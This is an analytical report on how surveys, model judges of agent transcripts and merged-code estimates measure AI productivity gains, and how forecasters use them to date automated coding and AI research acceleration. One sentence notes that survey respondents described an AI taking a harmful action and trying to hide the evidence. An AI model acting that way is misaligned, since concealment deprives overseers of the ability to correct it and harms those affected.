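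Cunningham and Whitfill call the most extreme cases "Cadillac tasks", which someone would never have done without AI because they took too long, but now does often because AI has made them quick. The name comes from an analogy in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), which compares AI to a Cadillac that suddenly costs the same as a Toyota, rather than to a discount on all cars. Someone who switches gets a better car but doesn't gain the full difference in price, because they would never have paid it.

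One of the two researchers began to build apps for personal use once Claude Code could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each would have taken months by hand, but he had written almost no such software before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much to him. Suppose a developer now spends one hour of an eight-hour day on an app that would have taken 200 hours by hand and is worth as much as two hours of ordinary work. With the other seven hours of work included, the day's output would have taken 207 hours by hand, so uplift on new tasks is 207 / 8, or about 26x. But the day is worth only nine hours of ordinary work, so uplift in value is 1.13x. Cadillac tasks could partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while growth in the wider economy stays modest.

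Asking people how much AI speeds up a task and how much of their time the task takes wouldn't be enough to determine how much AI raises their total output. In Cunningham's calculations, a fivefold speedup on work that used to take 10% of someone's time raises total output by 8.7% if the extra work is useless without more of everything else, by 17.5% if people keep dividing their hours as before, and by 40% if the faster work is a fairly good substitute for the rest. A survey that also asked how people divided their time before they had AI would help distinguish these cases.

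The inequality can fail if people misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR points out in a note on these measures. If the developer in the first example overestimated AI's help and spent four hours a day on dashboards and four on design, uplift on new tasks would rise to 5.5x, but uplift in value would be 0.97x, slightly worse than working without AI. This is a realistic worry, because the developers in METR's early-2025 trial kept using AI while it slowed them down.

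### METR's survey of technical workers

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The sample included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Besides a question about speed, METR asked about value in three ways:

1. How many months would it have taken you without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
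2. How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
3. What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, while the median answer for speed was 3x. One would expect the speed answer to be higher if people think of their new tasks when they estimate speed. METR had expected a larger gap. Someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand has an uplift on new tasks of at least 3.9x, however little the website is worth.

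Answers to the first and third questions differed noticeably, although they should have matched. If last month's work would have taken two months without AI, one month without AI would have produced half the value. The mismatch suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate in mind and that the wording influenced their answers.

METR also asked respondents to answer one of the value questions for other years. The median was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. Respondents gave all these answers within the same few weeks, so the figures are not a true time series. People who feel that AI has recently improved a lot may give a low figure for last year just to reflect that feeling. METR notes that the 1.3x is close to the speedup that developers in its early-2025 trial believed they had. Those beliefs were wrong, so the match suggests only that people remember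 their earlier impressions fairly consistently.

The sample is another weakness. METR found respondents through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X, and its staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their networks. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. With so few replies, a modest difference in willingness to respond can change the result substantially. Suppose METR emails 10,000 people, of whom 20% have gained a lot from AI. If 5% of those people and 1.25% of the others respond, METR gets 100 replies from each group. The overall response rate is 2%, and people with large gains make up half of the sample instead of a fifth.

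METR also checked whether each person's answers made sense together. It gave points for problems such as these:

- Someone's working time added up to 150% or more.
- Someone reported more experience with AI agents than with language models in general.
- The answers on speed and value disagreed about whether AI helped at all.

METR removed 10 of the 359 respondents for having more than five points for problems in their answers. About two-thirds of respondents had at least one problem, usually an impossible division of their working time. A stricter or looser cut-off would barely change most of the results, though the median for speed is more sensitive. These checks can catch careless answers, but someone who consistently overestimates AI's value by a factor of two would pass them all.

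METR also looked at the seven people who gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had made work public that METR could examine, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because the capabilities they described didn't fit its impression of what agents can do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value. It couldn't judge the remaining two. The typical answer isn't necessarily wrong by as much, since extreme answers are the most likely to contain large errors, and a few of them hardly affect a median.

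METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group in the survey. They know about the trial in which developers overestimated AI's help, and METR weakly favours the explanation that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. They may instead have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was equivalent to 29% of their salary for that month. METR considers this weak evidence that AI adds a lot of value, because some people said they would give up more than their entire pay and METR had to rely on Claude's estimates of salaries. The question is also a poor test of that value because an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer.

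### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

The staff of AI companies are a particularly important group, because forecasters want to know how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has surveyed its own employees several times, and METR gives the number of people in each survey:

| Survey | People |
|---|---|
| Study by Huang and colleagues, 2025 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 system card | Fewer than 20 |
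| Claude Opus 4.6 system card | Fewer than 20 |
| Claude Mythos system card | 130, in a poll on the chat service Slack |

(A system card is a document that an AI company publishes about a model's abilities and risks.)

Respondents to METR's survey reported a value uplift of about 2x, which METR considers consistent with what Anthropic's staff reported for Opus 4.6. The figure for Mythos seems to be about 4x, a tenth of the 40x that Redwood Research inferred from Anthropic's claim about doubling the pace of AI progress.

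Anthropic's two surveys aren't directly comparable, because both the number of people and the way Anthropic reached them changed. They therefore don't establish that its staff became twice as productive between the two models. The comparison would understate the growth if Anthropic had asked only enthusiastic users of Claude the first time and a wider group the second, or overstate it if the people most excited about Mythos were the most likely to answer a Slack poll.

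Sampling error is also large in the smallest surveys. With a random sample of 18 people, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the fifth-lowest answer to the fifth-highest. If those two answers were 1.5x and 3x, true medians of 1.6x and 2.9x would both be consistent with the survey. With 130 people, the interval is much narrower, running from about the 54th-lowest answer to the 77th-lowest. A larger sample doesn't correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't.

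METR mainly criticizes Anthropic's surveys for focusing on speed. It suspects that employees compare how long their current tasks take with AI to how long those tasks would have taken by hand, which measures uplift on new tasks. In the dashboard example, increasing AI's speedup on dashboards from 9x to 25x doubles the uplift on new tasks from 2x to 4x, but raises the uplift in value only from 1.32x to 1.50x. AI helps Anthropic's staff with far more than an eighth of their work, so their real gain in value was probably larger. Still, reported speed can double while value rises much less, even when the same people answer the same question both times.

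Anthropic could fix most of this fairly easily by asking the same random sample of staff the same question about value after each major release, and publishing the wording and the response rate. METR has said it would like to repeat its own survey inside the major AI companies, which would also allow comparisons between them.

### Why ask at all, and whom?

METR has published more evidence than most that people misjudge AI's effect on their work, but it still thinks surveys are useful. They are cheap, cover many kinds of work, and are easy to run inside an AI company. Trials are becoming more expensive because the gap between how long tasks take without AI and with it keeps growing. Surveys can also cover things that other methods can't easily measure. For instance, METR's respondents described cases in which an AI took a harmful action and tried to hide the evidence.

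Surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than experiments, but the difference doesn't show how much people exaggerate, because most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. As far as METR knows, its early-2025 trial is the only study that collected both survey and experimental estimates of the same quantity from the same people.

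METR's first recommendation to AI companies is to define the central question carefully and to ask about value instead of speed. Value is closer to what forecasters need to know, but it is harder to estimate. A developer can at least imagine doing a task by hand, but to estimate value they have to imagine a different month of work and decide what it would have been worth. The mismatch between answers to METR's own value questions shows how hard people find this.

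The second is to ask managers, or staff who study productivity, about the people they work with. Managers decide whether AI tools are worth their cost and see what a team delivers, so they may notice that many new dashboards haven't brought a product closer to release. They also aren't the ones working with the agent, which can make a task feel quicker than it was.

But managers have biases too. A manager who bought the tools or set targets for using them has a reason to believe they work. At companies where engineers pad their usage, managers see the padded numbers. The managers in New Relic's survey gave some of the highest estimates of AI's code share, although their companies were far from typical. A company would learn more by asking both managers and developers about the same teams. If developers report 3x and their manager sees 1.3x, someone can look at what the team produced and find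 out why the estimates differ.

METR would also shorten its own survey, since many participants complained of fatigue, and would test some of the answers against real choices. After participants state how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, the researchers could take it away from some of them. Participants would then have a reason to answer carefully, and those who spent a month without AI would have a recent comparison.

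Cunningham proposes a cheaper way to identify Cadillac tasks. Researchers could add a delay to AI tools, such as a minute of puzzles before each task, and see which tasks people stop doing. If someone abandons a task to avoid a minute's delay, the task can't have been worth much to them, even if it would have taken a week by hand.

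## Estimating time saved from agent transcripts and merged code

Surveys ask developers how long their work would have taken without AI. Researchers can ask a language model instead. The model reads a record of the work, either the transcript of a session with a coding agent or a change that a project has merged, and estimates how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same result by hand. The researchers can then divide that estimate by the time people actually spent:

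time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

This is a speed uplift, but only for the tasks in the record.

The ratio comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Claude read 100,000 Claude.ai conversations and estimated that the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes each on average without AI, and that AI reduced the time by about 80%, a factor of five. Claude had to guess both how long each task would have taken without AI and how long the user spent with it. The conversations didn't show any later work, such as an hour spent checking the answer. Later studies have tried to replace the guess about time spent with a record of when people worked.

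### METR's transcripts

*Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*, which Amy Deng of METR published in February 2026, covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR staff produced that January. The method had four steps:

1. One model, GPT-4o, summarised what the agent did in each turn but kept the code changes.
2. A second model, GPT-5, acted as the judge. It read the shortened transcript, decided which requests had succeeded, and estimated how long an engineer who already knew the project would have needed for those alone.
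3. Deng split each day into 10-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person typed at least one message in it.
4. For each person and day, Deng divided the judge's total by the working time.

The judge had instructions to give no credit for work the user rejected or abandoned, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced. Otherwise, an agent that introduced a bug and then fixed it would seem to have saved the time a person would need to do both.

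The seven people's factors ranged from 2.1x to 11.6x, or from about 1.5x to 13x once Deng allowed for variation from day to day.

The 10-minute windows can overcount or undercount the time a person spends. A single short message counts as ten minutes, but if the person then reads the agent's code for half an hour without typing, almost none of that time is counted. This undercount probably grows as agents work for longer and leave more to read, which would inflate the factor.

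### How accurate is the judge?

Deng compared the judge's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and one estimated another eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones. At a factor of three, the judge's estimate for a task that a person put at two hours could be anywhere from 40 minutes to six hours.

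The judge was better at ranking tasks, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. Deng notes that this is higher than the 0.67 human developers achieved in a test reported by Anthropic. But the 0.67 is the correlation between developers' forecasts and the time tasks actually took, while the 0.83 is between the judge's guesses and people's guesses, because nobody was timed doing any of METR's 34 tasks by hand.

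Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's time estimates with recorded times for 1,000 tasks from open-source projects. The model was given only each task's title and description, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times. It also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. If a model estimates an hour for every 20-minute fix, a developer who makes 24 such fixes will appear to have done 24 hours of work instead of eight.

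With thousands of transcripts, random errors mostly cancel out, but a consistent bias remains. In most of METR's 34 cases, the judge's estimate was longer than the person's. Deng suggests several reasons. The judge tends to count a task as successful if the user closes the session without complaint. It also processes each transcript separately, so it can count the same feature twice if someone discards a first attempt and starts again in a new session. And it estimates the time an experienced engineer in general would need, while METR's staff mostly do the work they know best and would be quicker at it.

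### When self-reports are the lower figure

Deng also asked several staff members, at the end of the day or the next morning, how many times faster they had completed that day's Claude Code tasks than they would have without it. All their answers were below the factor Deng had calculated from the judge's estimates, and most were below its 90% confidence interval.

In this case, a researcher who switched from a survey to a model judge to remove exaggeration would have gotten a higher estimate of time saved. This is unexpected because METR's early-2025 trial gave self-reports a reputation for being inflated.

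The trial compared developers' beliefs with timed work, but here both figures depend on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI, so the difference between them doesn't show that METR's staff underestimated their speedup. If the true speedup was 2x, a person who said 3x and a judge whose estimates implied 5x would both have overestimated it.

METR's staff may also be unusually cautious, as their low answers in METR's survey suggested. They may also have included time spent waiting for an agent, which the 10-minute windows mostly leave out. The same ambiguity had already come up in METR's second trial (METR, 2026). But the judge's time estimates were also longer than people's on most of the 34 tasks, so they are probably at least part of the problem.

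### From assisted tasks to a whole job

Even a correct factor would overstate how much AI speeds up a person's work as a whole, because people don't use a coding agent for everything. In Deng's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code at 4x and four hours in meetings at 1x:

(4 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 2.5x

The same calculation greatly lowers most of the results in METR's study. The last column below assumes an eight-hour day in which AI has no effect outside Claude Code.

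| Staff member | Main agents running at once | Hours a day with Claude Code | Factor on assisted tasks | Factor over eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6x | Not applicable |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3x | 3.7x |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1x | 3.0x |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9x | 1.7x |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3x | 1.9x |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2x | 1.9x |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1x | 1.2x |

The median falls from 3.9x to 1.9x. Even 1.9x is too high, because the hours are averaged only over days when the person used Claude Code, and G used it on just 11 days that month.

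The diluted figure is still based on the tasks people choose now that they have AI. If Deng's researcher had also split the day evenly between coding and meetings before AI, the old day's work would now take five hours, an uplift of only 1.6x. The gain in value would normally be between 1.6x and 2.5x.

People also use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. Of the eight pull requests that one staff member assessed, three and a half were of this kind, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If that work was worth nothing, a factor of 4x for this person would fall to about 2.1x. One session in the study had a factor of 196x. The user sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, which took about four minutes of the user's time. The judge estimated that the evaluation would have taken 13 hours by hand, but it seems unlikely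 that anyone would have spent that long on it.

For these reasons, Deng calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on the true uplift. It is soft because someone could gain more from AI in work that Claude Code doesn't record, such as questions to a chatbot, though Deng doubts this was true of METR's staff.

The same problem affects estimates for the whole economy. Anthropic's fivefold speedup, applied to the roughly 11% of work for which people regularly use Claude, implies a productivity gain of about 17%. METR (2026) objects that, within each kind of work, people pick the tasks AI is best at. A fivefold speedup from using Claude on one memo may not hold for every memo in the job.

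### Agents that run in parallel

Staff member A, who had by far the highest time-savings factor in METR's study, also ran the most agents at once. They often had more than ten terminal sessions open, and wrote detailed plans so that agents could sometimes work alone for one to three hours. Seven people are too few to show that running agents in parallel causes large savings, since A may be better at using agents or have work that suits them better.

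When a developer runs several agents at once, the estimated speedup depends on how researchers count the developer's time. Suppose a developer supervises three agents for an hour, and each does something that would take two hours by hand. The developer has done six hours of work in one, a speedup of 6x. But if a researcher analyses the three transcripts separately and counts the full hour for each, the speedup for each is only 2x. Deng avoids this by counting each 10-minute window once, however many sessions the person was using. Deng also thinks METR's randomised trial may have understated what AI can do, because developers worked on their tasks one at a time.

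Agents' running time doesn't measure the human time they save. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every eight-hour day of human work. Agents weren't necessarily doing three-quarters of the research, because an agent might take three hours to do something a person could do in one, or ten minutes to do something that would take a person all day. Staff member A sometimes fed an agent the same instructions in an endless loop, which can keep it running without any useful work getting done. Over half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours also needed at least one human intervention.

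Heavy parallel use was still rare outside AI companies in mid-2026. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied one week of Codex use in June. Among OpenAI staff, 28.6% ran five or more agents at once at some point, while about two-thirds of users at other organisations never ran two at once. Agents ran for a combined 71 hours or more a day, approximately, for each of the top 1% of OpenAI staff, compared with a median of 2.5 hours. Savings measured at METR or OpenAI are therefore a poor guide to savings on an ordinary software team.

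### Merged code in OpenAI's repository

Researchers can avoid measuring human time by checking whether a person could have done a day's work in one day without AI. Epoch AI did this for Codex's public repository, adapting Deng's method to merged code. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated how long one engineer would have needed to make each change without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then divided those hours evenly among the days when the change's author made commits for it, and added up each person's hours for each day.

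The data include 7,524 merged pull requests from about 500 accounts, but the main results cover only 41 core contributors.

| Quarter | Days with merged work | At least 12 hours | At least 24 hours | 90% interval for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% | 0.7–5.8% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% | 0.3–1.8% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% | 0.5–2.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% | 4.1–6.5% |
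| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% | 6.8–9.9% |

The share of days with more than 24 hours of estimated work rose from 2.0% to 8.2% in a year, but dipped in between. The 2.0% is a weak baseline because it represents two days out of 101, from the weeks after the repository opened in mid-April 2025. The rise from late 2025 to 2026 is much clearer. However, the intervals treat every day as independent, and days by the same engineer are likely to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

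The share of days above 24 hours also grew much faster than the amount of work. In the third quarter of 2025, 7.1% of days had at least 12 hours of estimated work. If every day's total had doubled, all of those days would have reached 24 hours, and the share would have risen from 0.7% to 7.1%. The actual twelvefold rise, to 8.2%, is therefore about what we would expect if each day's estimated work had slightly more than doubled.

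The estimated hours depend heavily on the judge. The three judges agreed closely on which changes were larger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates Epoch AI used are double the true figures, the 8.2% of days rated at 24 hours of work or more actually contained 12 hours or more, which a determined engineer could manage by hand. Epoch AI also gave a judge more time to reason on 20 pull requests, then added the full code and tools for reading files. The estimates barely changed, but that doesn't show they are accurate. METR's comparison with human estimates doesn't show this either, because METR's judge read whole transcripts, while Epoch AI's judges saw only the finished change and its description.

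Commit dates can also misrepresent when work was done. If an engineer works on a change for a week but commits all of it on Friday, the whole week's work is dated to Friday. Epoch AI has no independent record of working hours to check the dates against.

Epoch AI treats its results as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. But the bound applies only to merged code. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at JetBrains for five weeks and found no commits in 12.9% of the weeks in which an engineer had used agents. In a separate company survey, technical staff had used an agent for something other than writing code in 89% of the cases they described. A count of merged changes leaves out any time AI saved on planning, analysis or abandoned experiments, while a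 transcript would include at least some of it.

Johnston and colleagues report a similar trend among people with individual Codex accounts. The share who sent at least one request that a model estimated would take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Some of this rise could come from people sending more requests, which gives each person more chances to send a large one. But more requests would also have raised the share who sent at least one one-hour task, and that share only doubled, from 35.4% to 70.2%, so the requests probably did get bigger. The model estimated how long the requested work would take, whether or not Codex completed it. When Johnston and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 programming puzzles, its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the fastest solvers' times and were generally longer. The puzzles were short and self-contained,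 so they are a weak test of whether the model can recognise a full day's work.

### A guess that moves from person to model

The method replaces only part of a self-report. METR's study used message times instead of people's memory to estimate how long they had worked, which is an improvement. How long the work would have taken without AI is still a guess, though it now comes from a model instead of the worker.

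Researchers can track trends by giving the same judge the same instructions for work from any date, whereas surveys reach different people each year and often change their questions. Wanting to impress a manager can also skew survey answers, but not a judge's estimates. Outsiders can repeat the analysis because the Codex repository is public and Epoch AI has published its prompt, which isn't possible with most company figures.

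The judge's bias could still change as the code changes. For one METR staff member, the number of lines committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the judge's daily estimates. If newer agents write more lines for the same feature, the judge's estimates may rise even if the actual time saved doesn't. Switching to a newer judge could cause a similar jump unless researchers rescore the old work with it.

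METR could test its judge without running a new trial, because it already has time logs for the tasks that developers did without AI in early 2025. Comparing the judge's estimates with those logs would show how accurate the judge is for experienced developers working on their own projects, at least for tasks of a few hours.

Even a judge that passed this test could only estimate how long the work would have taken, not whether anyone would have done it. Researchers still have to ask the developer about that. METR had to rely on the developer's own account to learn that three and a half of those eight pull requests wouldn't have existed without AI.

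## Using these data to forecast the automation of AI research

Forecasters also need to know how long work would have taken without AI, particularly at the few companies that build the leading models. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, began using developers' speedups to predict when AI will automate coding. It defines that milestone as the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

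The group's earlier forecasts relied on METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. Uplift is easier to relate to that milestone, because if AI makes engineers 20 times as fast, their old work takes 5% of the time it used to, leaving them little to do.

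### From a speedup to a date

The simplest version of the model tracks (uplift − 1), which is zero when AI makes no difference. It assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a constant rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

months left = doubling time × log2((uplift at milestone − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2x in August 2026, the doubling time at five months and the milestone at 20x:

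5 × log2(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

Uplift would reach 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after fifteen and 17x after twenty, and AI would pass the milestone in May 2028. Other plausible inputs give very different dates:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Milestone | Months left | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
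| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The 4x is the geometric mean of answers in Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey. The 1.2x and 1.04x come from METR's late-2025 trial. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, because Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) think the trial understated the speedup, as they write in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. He also considered a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the uplift for all AI research labour at 1.7x. The 32x milestone is the median in the group's full model. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20x for the simple model.

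The forecast depends more on the trend in uplift than on its level. If (uplift − 1) is half of what Kokotajlo assumed, the milestone arrives one doubling time, or five months, later than forecast. If the doubling time is twice as long as assumed, the milestone arrives 21 months later.

The full model allows for AI speeding up its own development, so growth gets faster as the milestone approaches. The three authors then adjusted the results using their own judgement. Their median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, whose 90th percentile was 2070. They also tried anchoring the model to time horizons and to AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. They found this encouraging, but they chose the inputs for every method and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing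 views.

### Does a steady bias leave the trend intact?

The doubling time comes mostly from self-reports. According to Lifland and colleagues, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months in Anthropic's staff surveys. So (uplift − 1) rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each.

The second survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Its release was therefore moved to the later date when the trend would have reached its level, which lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

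The authors accept that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift. But they argue that the growth rate is still informative unless the bias has been "significantly increasing over time". Whether this is right depends on what kind of bias it is:

| Assumed bias | True uplift at the start | True uplift seven months later | True doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25x | 4x | 2.0 months |
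| Reports always double (uplift − 1) | 1.13x | 2.5x | 2.0 months |
| Reports inflate (uplift − 1) by a factor that grows from 1 to 3 | 1.25x | 2x | 3.5 months |
| Reports always inflate uplift itself by 1.2 | 1.04x | 3.3x | 1.2 months |

The argument works for the second row. If staff always report twice the increase in speed that AI provides, the error cancels out of the growth rate, and correcting it only delays the forecast by one doubling time.

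The third row assumes that a growing bias explains much of the reported growth. This is a realistic possibility because people who think of their new tasks when they answer will increasingly overstate AI's value as it improves. The resulting doubling time of 3.5 months happens to match the paper's adjusted figure, but the two corrections address different problems. Applying both gives a doubling time of about 6.3 months. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the milestone would then fall in late 2028.

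The last row also has a constant bias, but correcting for it shortens the doubling time, perhaps unexpectedly. Dividing both answers by 1.2 leaves hardly any uplift at the start, so the later figure implies even faster growth. METR's early-2025 trial measured a larger error of this kind, a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 1.25x by 1.5 gives 0.83x, which is a slowdown. That makes (uplift − 1) negative, so no number of doublings can bring it to 19.

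The doubling-time calculation is mainly a warning about how much the result depends on the first survey. If the later 4x figure was correct, the doubling time is 1.4 months if the true uplift at the first survey was 1.1x, and 2.4 months if it was 1.4x. Few people could tell from memory whether AI had made them 10% or 40% faster.

Changes in the sample can also look like growth. Suppose a fifth of Anthropic's staff would always report 5x and everyone else would always report 1.5x. A representative survey would average 2.2x. If the 5x group made up half of the next sample, the average would be 3.25x. Uplift − 1 would then rise from 1.2 to 2.25, or about 0.9 doublings. Subtracting that from the reported trend would lengthen the doubling time from 2.0 to 2.6 months.

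The wording of the question could matter more. In the dashboard example, the same developer could truthfully report 1.33x for value or 2.13x for speed on new tasks. Switching from the first question to the second would add about 1.8 doublings even if the developer's work stayed the same, and removing those doublings would lengthen the doubling time to 3.8 months. Anthropic's surveys differed in size and in how the company reached people, so some error of this kind is likely.

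METR's survey of technical workers asked the same people the same question about three dates, so the sample and wording don't change between them. Respondents put their value uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. These answers imply that the gain above 1x had a doubling time of about seven months in the first year and 20 months in the second. From 2x in March 2026, the first rate would lead to 20x in the summer of 2028 and the second in 2033. Neither date is a good forecast, because value uplift isn't coding uplift and most of these people don't work at AI companies. But the comparison shows how much the choice of survey can matter.

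Others doubt the 4x figure itself. METR (2026) notes that both reports behind the main self-reported figures urge great caution. Redwood Research says a natural reading of 4x is that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that AI was helping that much, and says he would radically shorten his forecast timelines if he believed it was.

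### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's 11-week investigation relied mainly on data about Anthropic's models, so it is a useful check on what the staff believe. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic shared data that included benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

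The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1x to 2.9x comes from using other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR settled on about 2x overall but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x, and not everyone on the team agreed.

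METR also reviewed employee surveys but gave them little weight. In informal Slack polls, staff voting with emoji reported, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

The roughly 15 interviews were more useful for explaining the acceleration than for measuring it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

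METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, though it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

The pace of progress therefore comes from tests of the models, but AI's contribution to it is another estimate of what would have happened without AI, which is harder to check. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks.

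METR offers two possible reasons why its estimate drops to 1.4x when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its competitors may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

### From faster coding to faster research

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be. Her estimate has three steps:

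1. AI capabilities improve through more training compute and through better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. She uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty in METR's result.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, methods improve in proportion to the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
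3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first. Keeping up the faster pace therefore takes more and more labour, and after several months the necessary uplift might be about 10x.

Cotra's 10x applies to everything researchers do, as if they had ten days for every day that passed outside the company. Achieving this would take far more than a tenfold increase in code. In Kwa's formula, if coding took half of researchers' time before AI and AI helped with nothing else, ten times the code would give 3.2 times the output, and ten times the output would require a hundred times the code.

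The calculation can also start from the increase in merged code. In Kwa's example, Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code translated to 2.8 times the output per researcher. Cotra's second step takes the square root of that figure, so methods would improve about 1.7 times as fast. If methods account for between half and two-thirds of overall progress, as her first step implies, capabilities would improve only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

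Some research tasks may also be much harder to automate than coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest capability tests, which included tasks that depend on judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the models' evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). An AI could therefore meet the definition of an Automated Coder while people still chose what to research.

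Cotra says that her 10x figure "lines up surprisingly well" with the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is weak support because her figure is very uncertain, as she acknowledges, and depends on the assumption that AI caused most of the acceleration, while the 12x is an average of emoji votes.

The August model offers another way to check the 12x. If 12x were coding uplift, (uplift − 1) would have grown from 3 in the April survey to 11 in the October poll, doubling about every 3.2 months. At that rate, uplift would reach 20x in another two and a half months, around January 2027. Kokotajlo's inputs put coding uplift in October at only about 2.3x. If Anthropic still depends heavily on its human engineers in the spring of 2027, the poll was probably measuring something other than the uplift used in the August model, or the staff were badly wrong.

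### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

According to Cotra, the version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the acceleration, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

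In its public risk report for August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. It was less confident in this estimate than before because its most concrete tests could no longer measure further improvement, according to Benzinga (2026).

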